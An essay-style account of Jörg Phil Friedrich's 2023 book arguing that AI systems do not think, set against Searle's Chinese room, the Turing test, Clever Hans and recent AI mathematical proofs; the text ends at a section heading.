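# Jörg Phil Friedrich's argument in "Degenerierte Vernunft" that AI systems do not think

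## The book, its author and the machines it is about

*Degenerierte Vernunft: Künstliche Intelligenz und die Natur des Denkens* ("Degenerate Reason: Artificial Intelligence and the Nature of Thinking") is a 2023 book by the German philosopher and IT entrepreneur Jörg Phil Friedrich. Friedrich argues that AI systems such as ChatGPT do not think. He holds that they work on different principles from human reason, and that we can learn nothing about what human reason is from how they work.

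The Munich publisher Claudius released the book within about a year of 30 November 2022, when the American company OpenAI opened its chat program ChatGPT to the public. The book is a 125-page essay that assumes no knowledge of philosophy. This account relies on a single review, *Jörg Phil Friedrich* (Riethmüller, 2024), which fills two pages in the journal *MEDIENwissenschaft*. The review quotes six passages with their page numbers and summarises the rest of the book. Four of the quotations are no longer than a clause, so it is important to distinguish Friedrich's words from Riethmüller's. For example, Riethmüller writes that ChatGPT's chatter is a "meaning-less" way of communicating. The adjective is his own, although he credits Friedrich with having shown this.

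Friedrich writes for online and print media and may well have returned to AI there, but this account does not draw on any essay or interview of his on AI from 2023 to 2026. A later essay, Friedrich (2024), in *Der plausible Gott und die Hoffnung in der Krise*, is about God and hope in times of crisis.

Going by the page numbers in the review, Friedrich opens the book with the hope that recent AI may prompt people to reconsider what human intelligence consists of (page 11). He does not expect the answer to be creativity. Since a machine can now produce comparable things, he suggests, the works that people admired as the highest human achievements may have been a diversion from what makes us human (pages 8 and 9). This is odd because a year later he describes the human being as a creative creature, though the theological sense of "creative" may be different.

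Next, Friedrich questions the contrast between "artificial" and "natural", and then turns to "intelligence" and "reason". By page 27 he describes intelligence as the practice of understanding, and around page 33 he remarks that public discussion uses "intelligence" and "reason" more or less as synonyms. He then explains how AI works and discusses the Turing test (Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its written answers pass for a person's) and the difference between weak and strong AI. He concludes on pages 71 and 72 that AI systems do not think, so he has fewer than forty pages to cover the technology, the test and the distinction, and to make any argument from how the machines work to that conclusion.

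The title phrase comes up after Friedrich's verdict on whether AI systems think. In Riethmüller's summary, AI displays a degenerate reason because it is the product of a human rationality that has narrowed itself to science and become intoxicated by technical novelty. Friedrich contrasts this with the "wild beauty of natural reason" on page 105, then closes with at most twenty pages on the prospects of strong AI.

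### Friedrich before the AI book

Friedrich, born in 1965, took a degree in meteorology in 1989, then studied philosophy in the early 2000s and finished with a master's degree. He lives in Münster and has written about technology for more than a decade. He published his early texts as Jörg Friedrich, without the "Phil", so they are easy to miss.

Friedrich's first book on the subject was *Kritik der vernetzten Vernunft* ("Critique of Networked Reason"; Friedrich, 2012), subtitled a "philosophy for inhabitants of the net". The title plays on Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*, and the book's four parts take up Kant's four questions: what we can know, what we should do, what we may hope for, and what the human being is. Some chapter headings point towards the later book. One chapter is about artificiality, another is about the bodily presence that online communication lacks, and the last is about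 the idea that asking "why" is distinctively human.

Friedrich's *Vernetzt-Sein als Lebensbedingung?* (2013), a lecture he gave at the Protestant church congress in Hamburg a year later, shows what he meant by "networked reason". He argued that people wanted loose, revocable connections with one another long before there were computers, and that this want produced first social networks and then technical ones. He was opposing the common view that technology advances by itself and people can only adapt. His evidence was the many projects that had failed. Second Life, a virtual world that had alarmed commentators around 2008, was nearly forgotten by 2013 because, he said, it met no stable need.

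In the same lecture, Friedrich complained that networks reduce people to roles. A network has a topic, and its members exchange information in a particular role and can leave when they like. In a scientific network, people meet as scientists, and it makes no difference that one of them collects stamps or has teenage children. In a family, by contrast, a father is there as a whole person. Friedrich thought this reduction was hard to achieve when people are in the same room, but easy when they exchange short written messages. He traced the wish for networks to modern "functional" thinking, which relies on the logic of the natural sciences.

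His 2018 article in the Zeitschrift für Kulturphilosophie, a German journal for the philosophy of culture, extends the thought to digitalisation in general. According to its abstract, the main driver of digitalisation, more than digital technology itself, is a long history in which people translated their dealings with the world into information, and reality into data that machines can map and control. People do this because it makes the world safer and more predictable, but it leaves them helpless wherever the world can't be controlled.

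This and Riethmüller's summary of the title phrase seem to form one line of thought, in which machines reveal a one-sidedness that was ours first. That link is a reconstruction, but a fairly safe one. It would be less safe to apply the point about bodies to AI and infer that Friedrich thinks a chatbot cannot think because it has no body. Riethmüller doesn't quote or report any such argument from the AI book.

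In his book on religion, *Der plausible Gott* ("The Plausible God"), Friedrich (2019) argues that belief in a divine being is plausible, meaning that others can follow the reasons for it without having to accept them. He says in a personal foreword that he does not himself believe in God. One reason he gives for such belief is that a subject who can say "I", find things beautiful and tell good from evil is, in his view, more than mere matter, and an infinite mind might explain how such subjects came to exist. This view of the mind gives him a ready motive for doubting that a computer thinks, but the review gives no sign that the AI book uses it as a premise.

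One of Friedrich's methods does carry over to the AI book. To find out what existence is, he begins with the situations in which people say that something exists. Riethmüller found the same procedure in the AI book and objected that the standard is always what "we" mean when we talk of intelligence or of the artificial.

### How a language model produces an answer

ChatGPT runs on a language model. This is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. Engineers call the pieces tokens; they are words or parts of words. Suppose the text so far is:

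*The ice on the lake was too thin, so the children*

A model might give 34 per cent to "stayed", 22 per cent to "could", 15 per cent to "had" and far less than one per cent to "skated". (The figures are invented, but the pattern is typical.)

During training, the program predicts each next word in real text and compares its prediction with the word that actually follows. The penalty for a prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual word. If that word is "stayed" and the model gave it 34 per cent, the penalty is −ln 0.34, or about 1.08. If the model had been certain of "stayed", the penalty would have been zero. A second procedure works out, for each of the model's adjustable numbers (many billions in a large model), whether a small increase or decrease would have lowered the penalty, and makes that change. Afterwards the model might give "stayed"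 35 per cent, for a penalty of 1.05. The gain is tiny, but training continues through trillions of tokens.

In older "symbolic" AI, programmers wrote out knowledge as if-then rules, but nobody writes a rule about ice or children for a language model. Whatever connects thin ice with staying off the lake is somewhere in the model's billions of numbers, and got there because it improved predictions.

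To produce an answer, the program runs the same calculation but no longer changes the numbers. It picks one of the more likely next words, usually partly at random, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text. After "stayed" it may pick "on", then "the", then "shore". A three-hundred-word answer takes several hundred repetitions.

A model with only this training continues texts but does not necessarily answer questions. Given a question, it may well add more questions, as in a list of exam problems. So companies train it further. People write sample answers and judge which of two replies is better, and the procedure adjusts the model's numbers to make the kind of reply they prefer more likely. ChatGPT had this second training from the start. The media scholar Roberto Simanowski coined the German word *Zweiterziehung* ("second upbringing") for it. According to Filk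 (2026), in *Die Sprachmaschine als kulturstiftendes Medium*, he means that fine-tuning lays norms over the raw statistical model.

### What has changed since 2023

The version of ChatGPT that Friedrich had in mind usually began answering immediately and finished in one go. Three things have changed since then, and each affects what "the way these systems work" can mean.

Companies now give models extensive further training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematical problems with known results or software that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, a program marks them without relying on whether a person likes the answer, and the training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. A model can also find methods that were not in any of its original training text.

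Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, leading models have also written out long stretches of reasoning before they answer, in which they try an approach, find a mistake and start over. Training on tasks with checkable answers made this effective, because attempts with useful intermediate steps succeed more often.

People also use the models as agents. The model writes commands, for example to run code, search the web or change a file. A surrounding program carries them out and feeds the results back as new text, and the model responds with the next command. This can go on for hours without a person stepping in.

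The basic operation is still the one in the example about the ice. The model computes probabilities, the program picks a token, and the cycle repeats. The phrase "it only predicts the next word" therefore remains true of each single step. But it has become misleading as a description of the goal of training, because a good part of the training now rewards correct results regardless of whether the wording resembles anything a person wrote.

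Friedrich's verdict on pages 71 and 72 of his 2023 book rests on how AI systems arrive at their answers, and he grants that the answers can seem right. Better answers alone therefore do not refute him. Many other sceptics in 2023 pointed to blunders such as bad arithmetic and invented references, and improvements since then have greatly weakened their case. But Friedrich's argument needs an accurate picture of how the systems work, and how they work has partly changed since he wrote the book.

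### Weak and strong AI

Friedrich distinguishes between weak and strong AI, only the first of which exists. The terms have caused a lot of confusion. According to Riethmüller, Friedrich uses "weak AI" for the generative AI that now attracts so much attention, and "strong AI" for a machine with a mind like ours, which people have long imagined.

The American philosopher John Searle introduced the terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980). Weak AI was the claim that computers are a useful tool for studying the mind. Strong AI was the claim that a computer with the right program literally has a mind, that it understands things and has beliefs because it runs that program. Searle accepted the first claim and attacked the second with his Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules but understands none of it. He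 denied that running a program could be enough for a mind, but he did not deny that machines could think. He regarded the brain as a machine of sorts, and he left open that people might one day build something else with the same powers.

Friedrich can consistently side with Searle on page 71 and look ahead to strong AI at the end of the book. Searle's "strong AI" is a thesis, which a person can reject while still discussing "strong AI" as a machine that someone may build, perhaps by means quite different from today's.

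Both usages differ from a third, common in the press, in which "strong AI" means a system that performs as well as people at nearly everything. For Searle and, it seems, for Friedrich, performance does not determine whether an AI is strong. A model could outdo every living mathematician and still count as weak AI in the book's vocabulary, so long as nobody had shown that it has a mind. Riethmüller does not report whether Friedrich thinks strong AI is possible. One can safely ascribe to Friedrich the thesis that the AI systems of his day and their successors of the same type do not think, but there is no evidence that he makes the much larger claim that no machine ever could.

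## What Friedrich takes thinking to be

Friedrich's subtitle includes the phrase "the nature of thinking", but none of the passages Riethmüller quotes defines thinking. The closest they come is the standard Friedrich judges AI by, "the reasonable thinking of a human person" (pages 71 and 72). The meaning of this phrase depends on the words he examines earlier in the book.

Friedrich begins with what "we" mean when we call something artificial, intelligent or reasonable. Calling something artificial does not settle whether it is real, since an artificial flower is not a flower but artificial light is light. (The examples are not Friedrich's.) We have to settle what intelligence is before we can tell whether artificial intelligence is more like the flower or the light.

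### Intelligence as a practice

Friedrich writes on page 27 that intelligence "would be" the practice of understanding ("die Praxis des Verstehens"). The conditional suggests that he is explaining how people use the word rather than giving a technical definition.

Psychologists usually treat intelligence as an ability, which people have to varying degrees and a test can estimate. People keep an ability when they aren't using it, so a sleeping swimmer can still swim. A practice, such as medicine, exists only while people carry it on. They learn it from others who already do it, they do it well or badly, and colleagues correct them. One lucky diagnosis doesn't make someone a doctor. If Friedrich means "practice" in this sense, he locates intelligence in what people do over time, usually with one another, and a single right answer is weak evidence of it. Riethmüller quotes only the definition,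 so this reading is a reconstruction.

A friend who is travelling for work writes, "Could you look in on my mother on Thursday?" You know that the mother came out of hospital last week and hates fuss, so you take some soup round and say that you were passing. You notice whether she is eating, and you let your friend know that evening. If nobody comes to the door, you ring and try the neighbour, and if you still can't tell what your friend would want, you ask her. Someone who peered through the window and left would have complied with the literal wording, but most people would call that stupid, even if the person played chess well.

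The definition fits this case well. Understanding the request takes all of Thursday and includes noticing when you have got it wrong, and a test score would not measure most of that. But a chatbot given the same message could also suggest the soup and the tact, and ask what to do if nobody answers. Friedrich would presumably reply that a fitting suggestion is not yet understanding, but he would need more than the word "practice" to show it.

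The definition fits other cases less well. An engineer who works out why a footbridge sways is intelligent, and so is a crow that bends a wire into a hook to fetch food, yet nobody meant anything by the sway or the wire. If "understanding" also covered causes, as both the German *verstehen* and the English verb allow, a machine that finds the fault in the footbridge could fairly be called intelligent too. Friedrich therefore needs the narrower sense of understanding, grasping what something means, but this limits his definition to only part of what people call intelligence.

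### How intelligence differs from reason

On page 28 Friedrich adds that intelligence "evidently" goes beyond reason. Riethmüller asks how it does so and what makes it do so. This is Riethmüller's most damaging objection, because Friedrich treats as evident a claim he needed to explain.

The visit to the mother suggests one possible answer, though it is a guess at what Friedrich means. You can reason from an unanswered door to the thought that the mother may have fallen. Sensing that your friend is more worried than she admits and judging how much to tell her require something else. The publisher's description of sociologist Dirk Baecker's book on artificial and human intelligence, *Intelligenz künstlich und komplex*, mentions a "social intelligence" that consists in dealing creatively and productively with another person's freedom and one's own. If Friedrich had something like this in mind,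 reason would be one part of intelligence and tact another.

If intelligence is reason plus something more, a machine could reason without being intelligent. Yet on page 71 Friedrich separates AI from both human reason and human intelligence in a single sentence, as if the difference between them no longer mattered.

His remark on page 33 that public discussion treats the two words as synonyms makes his ranking of them harder to defend. If people use them interchangeably, he can't have learned from their usage that one goes beyond the other. Some German writers do separate the words, but they put reason above intelligence, the reverse of Friedrich's order. According to the blurb of Richard David Precht's *Künstliche Intelligenz und der Sinn des Lebens*, a popular philosopher's essay on AI and the meaning of life, AI has something to do with intelligence, hardly anything to do with *Verstand*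 (intellect) and nothing remotely to do with reason. Precht's publisher evidently expected general readers to take reason as the highest of the three.

The philosopher Matthias Kettner explains the confusion about intelligence better. His *Die künstliche und die natürliche Intelligenz der Gesellschaft* separates three ways of talking about it. Philosophers call rational beings "intelligences", psychologists study how intelligence varies among people and animals, and computer scientists talk about machine intelligence. In Kettner's view, trivialised and promotional versions of the computer scientists' talk dominate in the mass media. The AI industry may therefore already have shaped much of what newspaper readers understand by "intelligence", which is the standard Friedrich wants to use to judge the industry's products.

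### The appeal to what "we" mean

Riethmüller's broader complaint is that Friedrich leaves out the philosophical tradition and measures everything by everyday usage as Friedrich himself hears it. Alan Turing raised much the same difficulty in 1950, at the start of the paper that proposed his test. He wrote that if the ordinary meaning of "machine" and "think" settled whether machines can think, an opinion poll could answer the question, which he thought absurd. If usage decides the matter, the answer can also change while the machines stay the same. Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of thinking machines without expecting anyone to contradict them. The change came later than he predicted, but people now casually say that a chatbot has understood them, and some chat programs display the word "thinking" while the user waits.

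Friedrich still has a reasonable case for starting from usage. Jacob Rosenthal, in *Plausibilität, Interpretation und das Reflexionsgleichgewicht in der Philosophie*, describes an important kind of philosophical question as one about what "all of us" take for granted in everyday life. These certainties form the background of how we live, and we do not normally debate them. One such certainty is that people understand one another's requests, at least much of the time. People disagree about whether a machine understands them, so that cannot be taken for granted in the same way. Usage can give Friedrich clear human cases, but he needs an argument to draw conclusions about machines from them.

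Descartes and Kant, whom Friedrich leaves out, would have been useful here. In 1637 Descartes wrote that a machine might utter words, and even cry out when touched, but could never arrange words in varied ways to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. ChatGPT does roughly what he thought impossible. Readers who know the passage will want Friedrich to explain why flexible conversation, which Descartes thought sufficient to tell people from machines, is no longer enough. Kant would have helped with the unexplained step on page 28, since he distinguished the intellect, which brings experience under concepts, from reason, which draws inferences and looks for ultimate grounds.

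Riethmüller also objects that the book leaves out the whole current philosophical debate about AI, above all from the United States. Searle is a partial exception, though the intuition Friedrich takes from him was more than forty years old. The omission matters because Friedrich makes intelligence depend on understanding. A functionalist, who defines a mental state by what it does, would ask what understanding consists of beyond everything you did on that Thursday, and Friedrich needs to answer that question.

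The best defense of Friedrich, though it is a reconstruction, is that he was writing for beginners. They want to know whether ChatGPT thinks in their sense of the word, and a definition from Kant would answer a different question. An essayist can also use an argument without listing everyone who has made it before. This defense answers the complaint about missing names, but it doesn't excuse the lack of an explanation of how intelligence exceeds reason, which beginners need at least as much as professors do.

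### Creativity as a diversion

People who want to distinguish humans from machines have often pointed to creativity. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computing machine had no pretensions to originate anything. In 1949 the British neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he would not accept that a machine equaled the brain until it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto out of thoughts and emotions it had felt. A machine that produces something new undermines Lovelace's objection but not necessarily Jefferson's, because a critic can admire the machine's sonnet and still deny that it felt anything.

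Friedrich suggests that a machine's success at works such as the sonnet exposes them as a diversion. In his account, the methods and goals of art took on a life of their own because people thought them especially creative or masterful, and humanity may have misunderstood its own nature as a result (pages 8 and 9). He uses the word *Spielerei*, "plaything", and Riethmüller contrasts the passage with Schiller, who wrote in 1795 that human beings are fully human only when they play. Riethmüller calls Friedrich's thesis a strong one on which opinions may differ.

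Friedrich's argument depends on a premise he doesn't state in the quoted passage, that machines have none of the quality that makes us human. If people and machines can both produce admirable pictures, then making such pictures is not unique to people. But it follows that the pictures reveal nothing about what makes us human only if the premise is true. Otherwise, one could just as well conclude that the machine has acquired a little of that quality. Friedrich argues for something like the premise some sixty pages later, so his opening claim depends on his conclusion about AI and can't support it.

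One could also object that the machine's pictures are comparable to ours because it learned from them. Hayner (2025), in *Maschinendämmerung*, a critical essay on AI, stresses that AI rests entirely on existing data. On that view, a machine's success shows how much the earlier works contained and gives us no reason to think less of them. The objection is strong for imitations of a known style, but weaker where a system has found, by trial and error, a method that was in none of its training text.

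Friedrich can also be suspected of changing his criteria for thinking as machines meet them. *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a blog post on AI and Hegel, applies to the doubters a saying known as Tesler's theorem: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Once a machine does something that people took as a mark of intelligence, they stop taking it as one. Friedrich's treatment of creativity looks like a clear case. In his defence, he says what he puts in creativity's place, so critics can hold him to that. The suspicion would be justified if he demoted understanding in the same way once machines showed every ordinary sign of it.

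Precht's defence of humans avoids creativity too. Precht writes that people are sensitive beings, not deficient computers, and that they are defined by their contrast with AI, whereas earlier thinkers contrasted them with nature. This defence is attractive because no amount of machine-made art can refute it. But Precht shifts the question from thinking to feeling, while Friedrich wants to reserve thinking itself for humans.

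### Degenerate reason and its forerunners

By "degenerate reason" Friedrich means the narrowed, scientific and technical rationality that people had already adopted before they built machines that display it.

In an example of my own, not Friedrich's, a hospital manager with a narrowed rationality can work out how to shorten the average stay by a day, but no longer recognises that reason can also address whether a dying patient should stay another week because she likes the view.

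As Riethmüller notes, this diagnosis has forerunners whom Friedrich passes over. Herbert Marcuse argued in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) that industrial society had let technical efficiency crowd out any thought of a different way of living. Max Horkheimer, Marcuse's colleague in the Frankfurt School of social critics, called reason "instrumental" when people use it to calculate means but not to judge ends. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chat program ELIZA, used the idea to criticize his own profession in 1976, attacking the "imperialism of instrumental reason". He may be the closest forerunner, though Riethmüller doesn't name him.

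Hayner applies the diagnosis to language models and finds that they fit it almost uncannily well. He draws on Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, who held that modern thought eliminates the bodily side of thinking, as the computer now visibly does.

Ludwig Klages is a more troubling predecessor. In a work of 1929 to 1932 he described the intellect as an enemy that had invaded the living soul, and his hostility to modern rationality went together with antisemitism. Friedrich's "wild beauty of natural reason" (page 105) may remind a German reader of him. The resemblance is limited, because the beauty Friedrich praises belongs to reason. He wants more of reason than science and technology use, which puts him nearer to Marcuse. A sentence or two on the difference would have prevented the association. Friedrich should also explain what he means by "natural", since he began the book by questioning the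 contrast between natural and artificial.

The diagnosis doesn't fit the machines of 2023 neatly. A reason reduced to its technical side ought to be better at arithmetic than conversation, but the early ChatGPT was the reverse. Its training text included love poems and sermons as well as physics. Friedrich could answer that the narrowness lies in treating a love poem as data for prediction, regardless of what it is about. That is a fair point about the engineers' method, but a narrow method can produce broad results, so the history of how people came to build AI systems can't show that they don't think.

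The title also seems at odds with the verdict. If AI displays a reduced form of human reason, we should be able to learn something about the part that remains from how AI works, yet Friedrich says on page 71 that we can learn nothing from this about what makes up human reason. The claims are compatible if he thinks that the existence of AI shows what its makers value but that its mechanism shows nothing about how anyone thinks. Riethmüller doesn't report whether Friedrich draws this distinction.

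### Whether the definition leaves room for machines

Taken by itself, the phrase "the practice of understanding" does not exclude any machine. It does not refer to a brain, a body or a human being, and anything that took part in the practice would count as intelligent, whatever it was made of.

Friedrich's approach could rule out machine thinking by definition, because he asks what *human* intelligence consists of and takes his standard from what "we" say, mostly about one another. If intelligence simply means what people have, his conclusion that AI systems do not think is true but trivial, since they aren't people.

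*Verstehen* also has a history in German philosophy. Wilhelm Dilthey wrote in 1894 that we explain nature but understand the life of the mind, which he thought we do by drawing on our own inner experience. If Friedrich's "understanding" has this sense, only a being with an inner life can understand anything, and the only question left is whether a machine has one. The quoted definition doesn't commit him to Dilthey's view. The open reading, which doesn't require an inner life, is more charitable because it makes his thesis a substantial claim that could be false. It also leaves him with more to prove, because he then has to find something in the way AI systems work that keeps them from understanding.

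## Why the way AI works is said to rule out thinking

Friedrich's main argument, as far as Riethmüller quotes it, is two sentences long and appears on pages 71 and 72. Friedrich writes that after more than four decades, we have to agree with Searle's intuition. He argues that we can learn nothing about what makes up human reason from how AI systems work, and that what they do comes about differently, and on different principles, from what we regard as reasonable human thinking. He finds it closer to the training of a circus animal, which also doesn't know what it is doing when it gives a seemingly right answer to a question we normally think only rational beings could answer.

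Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. What AI systems do comes about differently from human thinking and follows other principles. (Quoted.)
2. So how they work tells us nothing about human reason. (Quoted, except for the "so".)
3. In their working principles they are more like a trained animal, which doesn't know what it is doing either. (Quoted.)
4. Nothing that works in this way thinks. (Supplied.)
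5. So AI systems do not think. (Supplied.)

In the quoted words, Friedrich denies only that AI does what a *human* person does in thinking reasonably, which is a weaker claim than step 5. His comparison with the animal suggests that he means the stronger claim, but he needs step 4 to reach it, and he neither states nor defends step 4 in the quoted sentences.

### The Turing test and the Chinese room

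Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, started from a party game. A man and a woman in another room type answers to an interrogator, who has to work out which is which while the man tries to mislead him. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In one sample exchange, the player takes about thirty seconds to add two five-digit numbers and gets an answer that is off by a hundred, as a person might.

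Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Machines have reached that level, though later than he expected. In five-minute conversations run by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen in 2025, interrogators mistook OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had been told to play a particular sort of person, for the human 73 per cent of the time.

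Müller points out in *Philosophy of AI* that whether passing the Turing test proves anything about thinking depends on whether intelligence is only intelligent behaviour or also involves internal structure. Friedrich wants to look at the internal structure. For people who agree with him, Thies retells a parody of the test in his AI lecture *Muß der Mensch abdanken?* (1989). Someone sticks a foot through a hole in a wall. A rock falls on the foot, then a person steps on it, and if its owner can't tell the difference, people and rocks are supposedly identical. The parody is a little unfair to Turing, because his interrogator may ask about anything.

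Searle gives the serious version of the same doubt in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He imagines himself in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese and can identify the symbols only by their shapes. In Thies's retelling, a slip with one squiggle comes under the door, and Searle looks up in the rulebook which squiggle to send back. The first means "How are you?" and the second "Fine, thanks for asking." If the rules are good enough, the people outside will believe that there is a Chinese speaker in the room. Searle does everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he understands none of the Chinese, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. Nimtz (2012) explains that Searle was arguing against functionalism as a whole, not only against AI research. Functionalism defines a mental state by what it does,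 so on that view a room that does everything a Chinese speaker does with written questions should understand them.

The best-known reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the slips. The system as a whole may understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as no single nerve cell of a Chinese speaker understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that he would in effect be running a second mind whose thoughts he need not share, an idea Searle found absurd.

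The systems reply seems stronger for a language model than it was for the programs of 1980. The man would need more than a million years, at one multiplication a second, to produce a three-hundred-word answer from a model with a hundred billion adjustable numbers, and asking him what the answer was about would be pointless. Our confident intuition is about the man, and few of us have a reliable intuition about a calculation of that size. The reply still does not prove that the system understands.

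Friedrich grants that a machine's answers can seem right, but he takes intelligence to be the practice of understanding. He sides with Searle because he needs a case of right answers without understanding, and the Chinese room provides one. But unlike Friedrich's argument, Searle's doesn't depend on computers working differently from people. Searle said that even a program that imitated every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain wouldn't understand Chinese, and he allowed that Martians made of quite different stuff might have minds. His criterion is whether a mechanism has causal powers equal to those of the brain. Friedrich can therefore agree with Searle's conclusion, but he can't use Searle's argument to support step 4.

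### The trained animal

The comparison with a circus animal fits the technology rather well in one respect, because companies strengthen whatever led a model to the replies people preferred, much as a trainer rewards an animal with sugar. Neither the quotation nor Riethmüller mentions a specific animal, so the following case is only an illustration, but it is by far the best documented.

In 1904 a retired mathematics teacher, Wilhelm von Osten, was showing a horse called Hans in a Berlin courtyard. Hans answered questions about sums, spelling and the calendar, mostly by tapping with his right forefoot. Von Osten charged nothing and sincerely believed that Hans could think. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested the horse that October and November and published a book about it in 1907.

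In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes alternating trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did, so that nobody could blame the failures on a tired or moody horse. For the sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another. Neither man knew the other's number, so only Hans could have known the total. They then repeated each sum with the result known.

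| Task | Right when the questioner knew | Right when the questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping the number on a card | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
| Finding a given word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Pfungst attributed the few successes in the last column to chance. He then fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89 per cent of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, but in only 2 of the 35 in which he certainly could not.

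The cue turned out to be a movement of the head. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up a little and Hans stopped. The questioners didn't know they were doing this. Rosa, a mare then appearing in a Berlin variety theatre, is closer to Friedrich's circus. Her exhibitor stood upright while she tapped and bent forward to stop her, which the audience couldn't see from the front.

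Hans shows clearly that right answers can come from something other than a grasp of the question, but he is a less convincing example of a creature that does not think. With the blinders on, he strained to see the questioner and tore at his lines when anyone tried to tie him. He had learned to read people's head movements better than a circus manager could, and Searle himself holds that animals' brains give them intentionality, the capacity to have thoughts or wishes about something. The man in the Chinese room also thinks, in English, about shapes and rules. Both comparisons therefore involve a thinker who fails to understand one particular thing. To conclude from them that a machine doesn't think at all, Friedrich would have to show that nothing in the machine corresponds even to Hans watching for the nod.

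### Proofs that nobody could have cued

AI systems do sometimes succeed in the way Hans did. Crawford writes in *Atlas der KI* that people in machine learning tell his story as a warning that you can't always know what a model has learned from its data. In 2019, for example, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found that an image classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright tag on many of the horse photographs.

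Pfungst also found a less obvious way that answers could reach Hans. Hans gave the right weekday for four dates out of fourteen, and his keeper, who was standing nearby, knew those four. A language model's training text can supply answers in a similar way. If someone once wrote the answer down, a correct response shows little, even when the person typing the question doesn't know the answer, so a fair test needs questions whose answers nobody knew.

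By 2026 AI systems had produced many new mathematical results. In May, according to an article on *Quanta Magazine*'s *Artificial intelligence* page, OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Human mathematicians improved on the result within weeks, but it was new and used ideas from a distant field. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that by August another internal OpenAI model had solved ten more significant open problems. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about how hard it is even to approximate the best solution to many problems. According to Aaronson's post "The Mathocalypse", Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years,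 judged the construction in the proof to be completely new.

These results refute the suggestion that the models merely pick up answers from whoever is asking, because no questioner knew the answers. Chance doesn't explain the results either, since nobody arrives at a long proof by guessing at random, the way a tapping horse might sometimes hit on a seven. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture also has a version for Lean, a program that checks every step mechanically and can't give unintended cues. Friedrich's phrase "seemingly right" no longer fits, since the answers are right.

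This would settle the matter by Pfungst's standard. He wrote that if Hans answered correctly when the questioner didn't know the answer, one could conclude that the horse could think independently, because only a rational process could produce such answers. But a pocket calculator would have added the whispered numbers correctly 31 times out of 31, and hardly anyone believes that a calculator thinks. Hans's correct answers had to come from either a cue or reasoning, whereas a machine's can also come from a mechanical procedure that involves no understanding. Friedrich can say that a theorem-proving model is a far more powerful example of such a procedure.

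This is a good reply, but it has a weakness. A calculator's designers know a method for adding and build it in, whereas nobody had a method for proving the Unique Games Conjecture. The model had to find an approach that would work, which is a large part of what we call thinking when a mathematician does it. The proofs therefore make it harder to deny that the models reason in some sense, but they leave open whether the models understand what they prove.

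Friedrich might also argue that the model, like his animal, doesn't know what its answer means to us. One of the ten problems of August was about whether players of certain quantum games can do better by playing many rounds at once. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, recalls spending a couple of years on it as a graduate student, and writes of the whole set of problems, "I feel their importance in my bones." A proof gives no evidence that the model felt anything like this. But if a bored student worked out a proof without caring about it, we would still say that the student was thinking.

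### From a different process to no thinking

Even if every quoted step is true, the argument establishes only that AI systems do not think *as people do*. To conclude that they do not think at all, Friedrich has to assume that all thinking works on human principles, which his opponents dispute. In 1950 Turing asked whether machines might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but is very different from what a man does. He worried that such a machine would unfairly fail his test, and he called this objection a very strong one.

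The octopus shows the gap between working differently from us and not thinking. About two thirds of its nerve cells are in its arms, and its ancestors split from ours more than half a billion years ago. If an octopus works out how to open a jar, it does so by a process quite unlike ours. Perhaps it isn't thinking, but nobody would conclude that just from how its nervous system is built.

For functionalists, the belief that the ice is thin is whatever state arises from signs of thin ice and, together with a wish to stay dry, keeps you on the shore. Nerve cells can play that role, but something else might too. Müller notes that the same computation can run on cogs, relays or DNA.

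Yet functionalists don't have to ignore how a thing works. The American philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up the next line. It would pass Turing's test, but most people, including many functionalists, deny that it would be thinking. So Friedrich is right that the process can count against a machine, but he needs to identify a particular feature that thinking requires and AI lacks. Block's machine doesn't work anything out, because its makers did all of that beforehand. The same can't be true of a model that proves an open conjecture, and when Friedrich refers to "other principles", he doesn't specify what such a model lacks.

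Step 1 is also open to doubt, because nobody knows in any detail what principles human thinking follows. According to predictive processing, a contested theory, the brain constantly predicts what its senses will report and corrects itself when it is wrong. Müller suggests that if this theory is correct, some weaknesses of machine learning may be quite similar to those of human choice. The similarity would still be very abstract, since a brain controls a body while a language model continues text. But how different two processes are depends on the level at which they are described, and Friedrich doesn't specify in the quoted passages which level matters.

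Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1 either. A process unlike ours can still teach us something about our own, for instance by showing which abilities don't require everything people have. Müller goes almost to the opposite extreme, holding that we have to understand AI to understand ourselves.

### Which machines the argument covers

Riethmüller doesn't report what Friedrich expects of strong AI, so the scope of the argument has to be judged from its premises, which are about the AI systems that existed in 2023.

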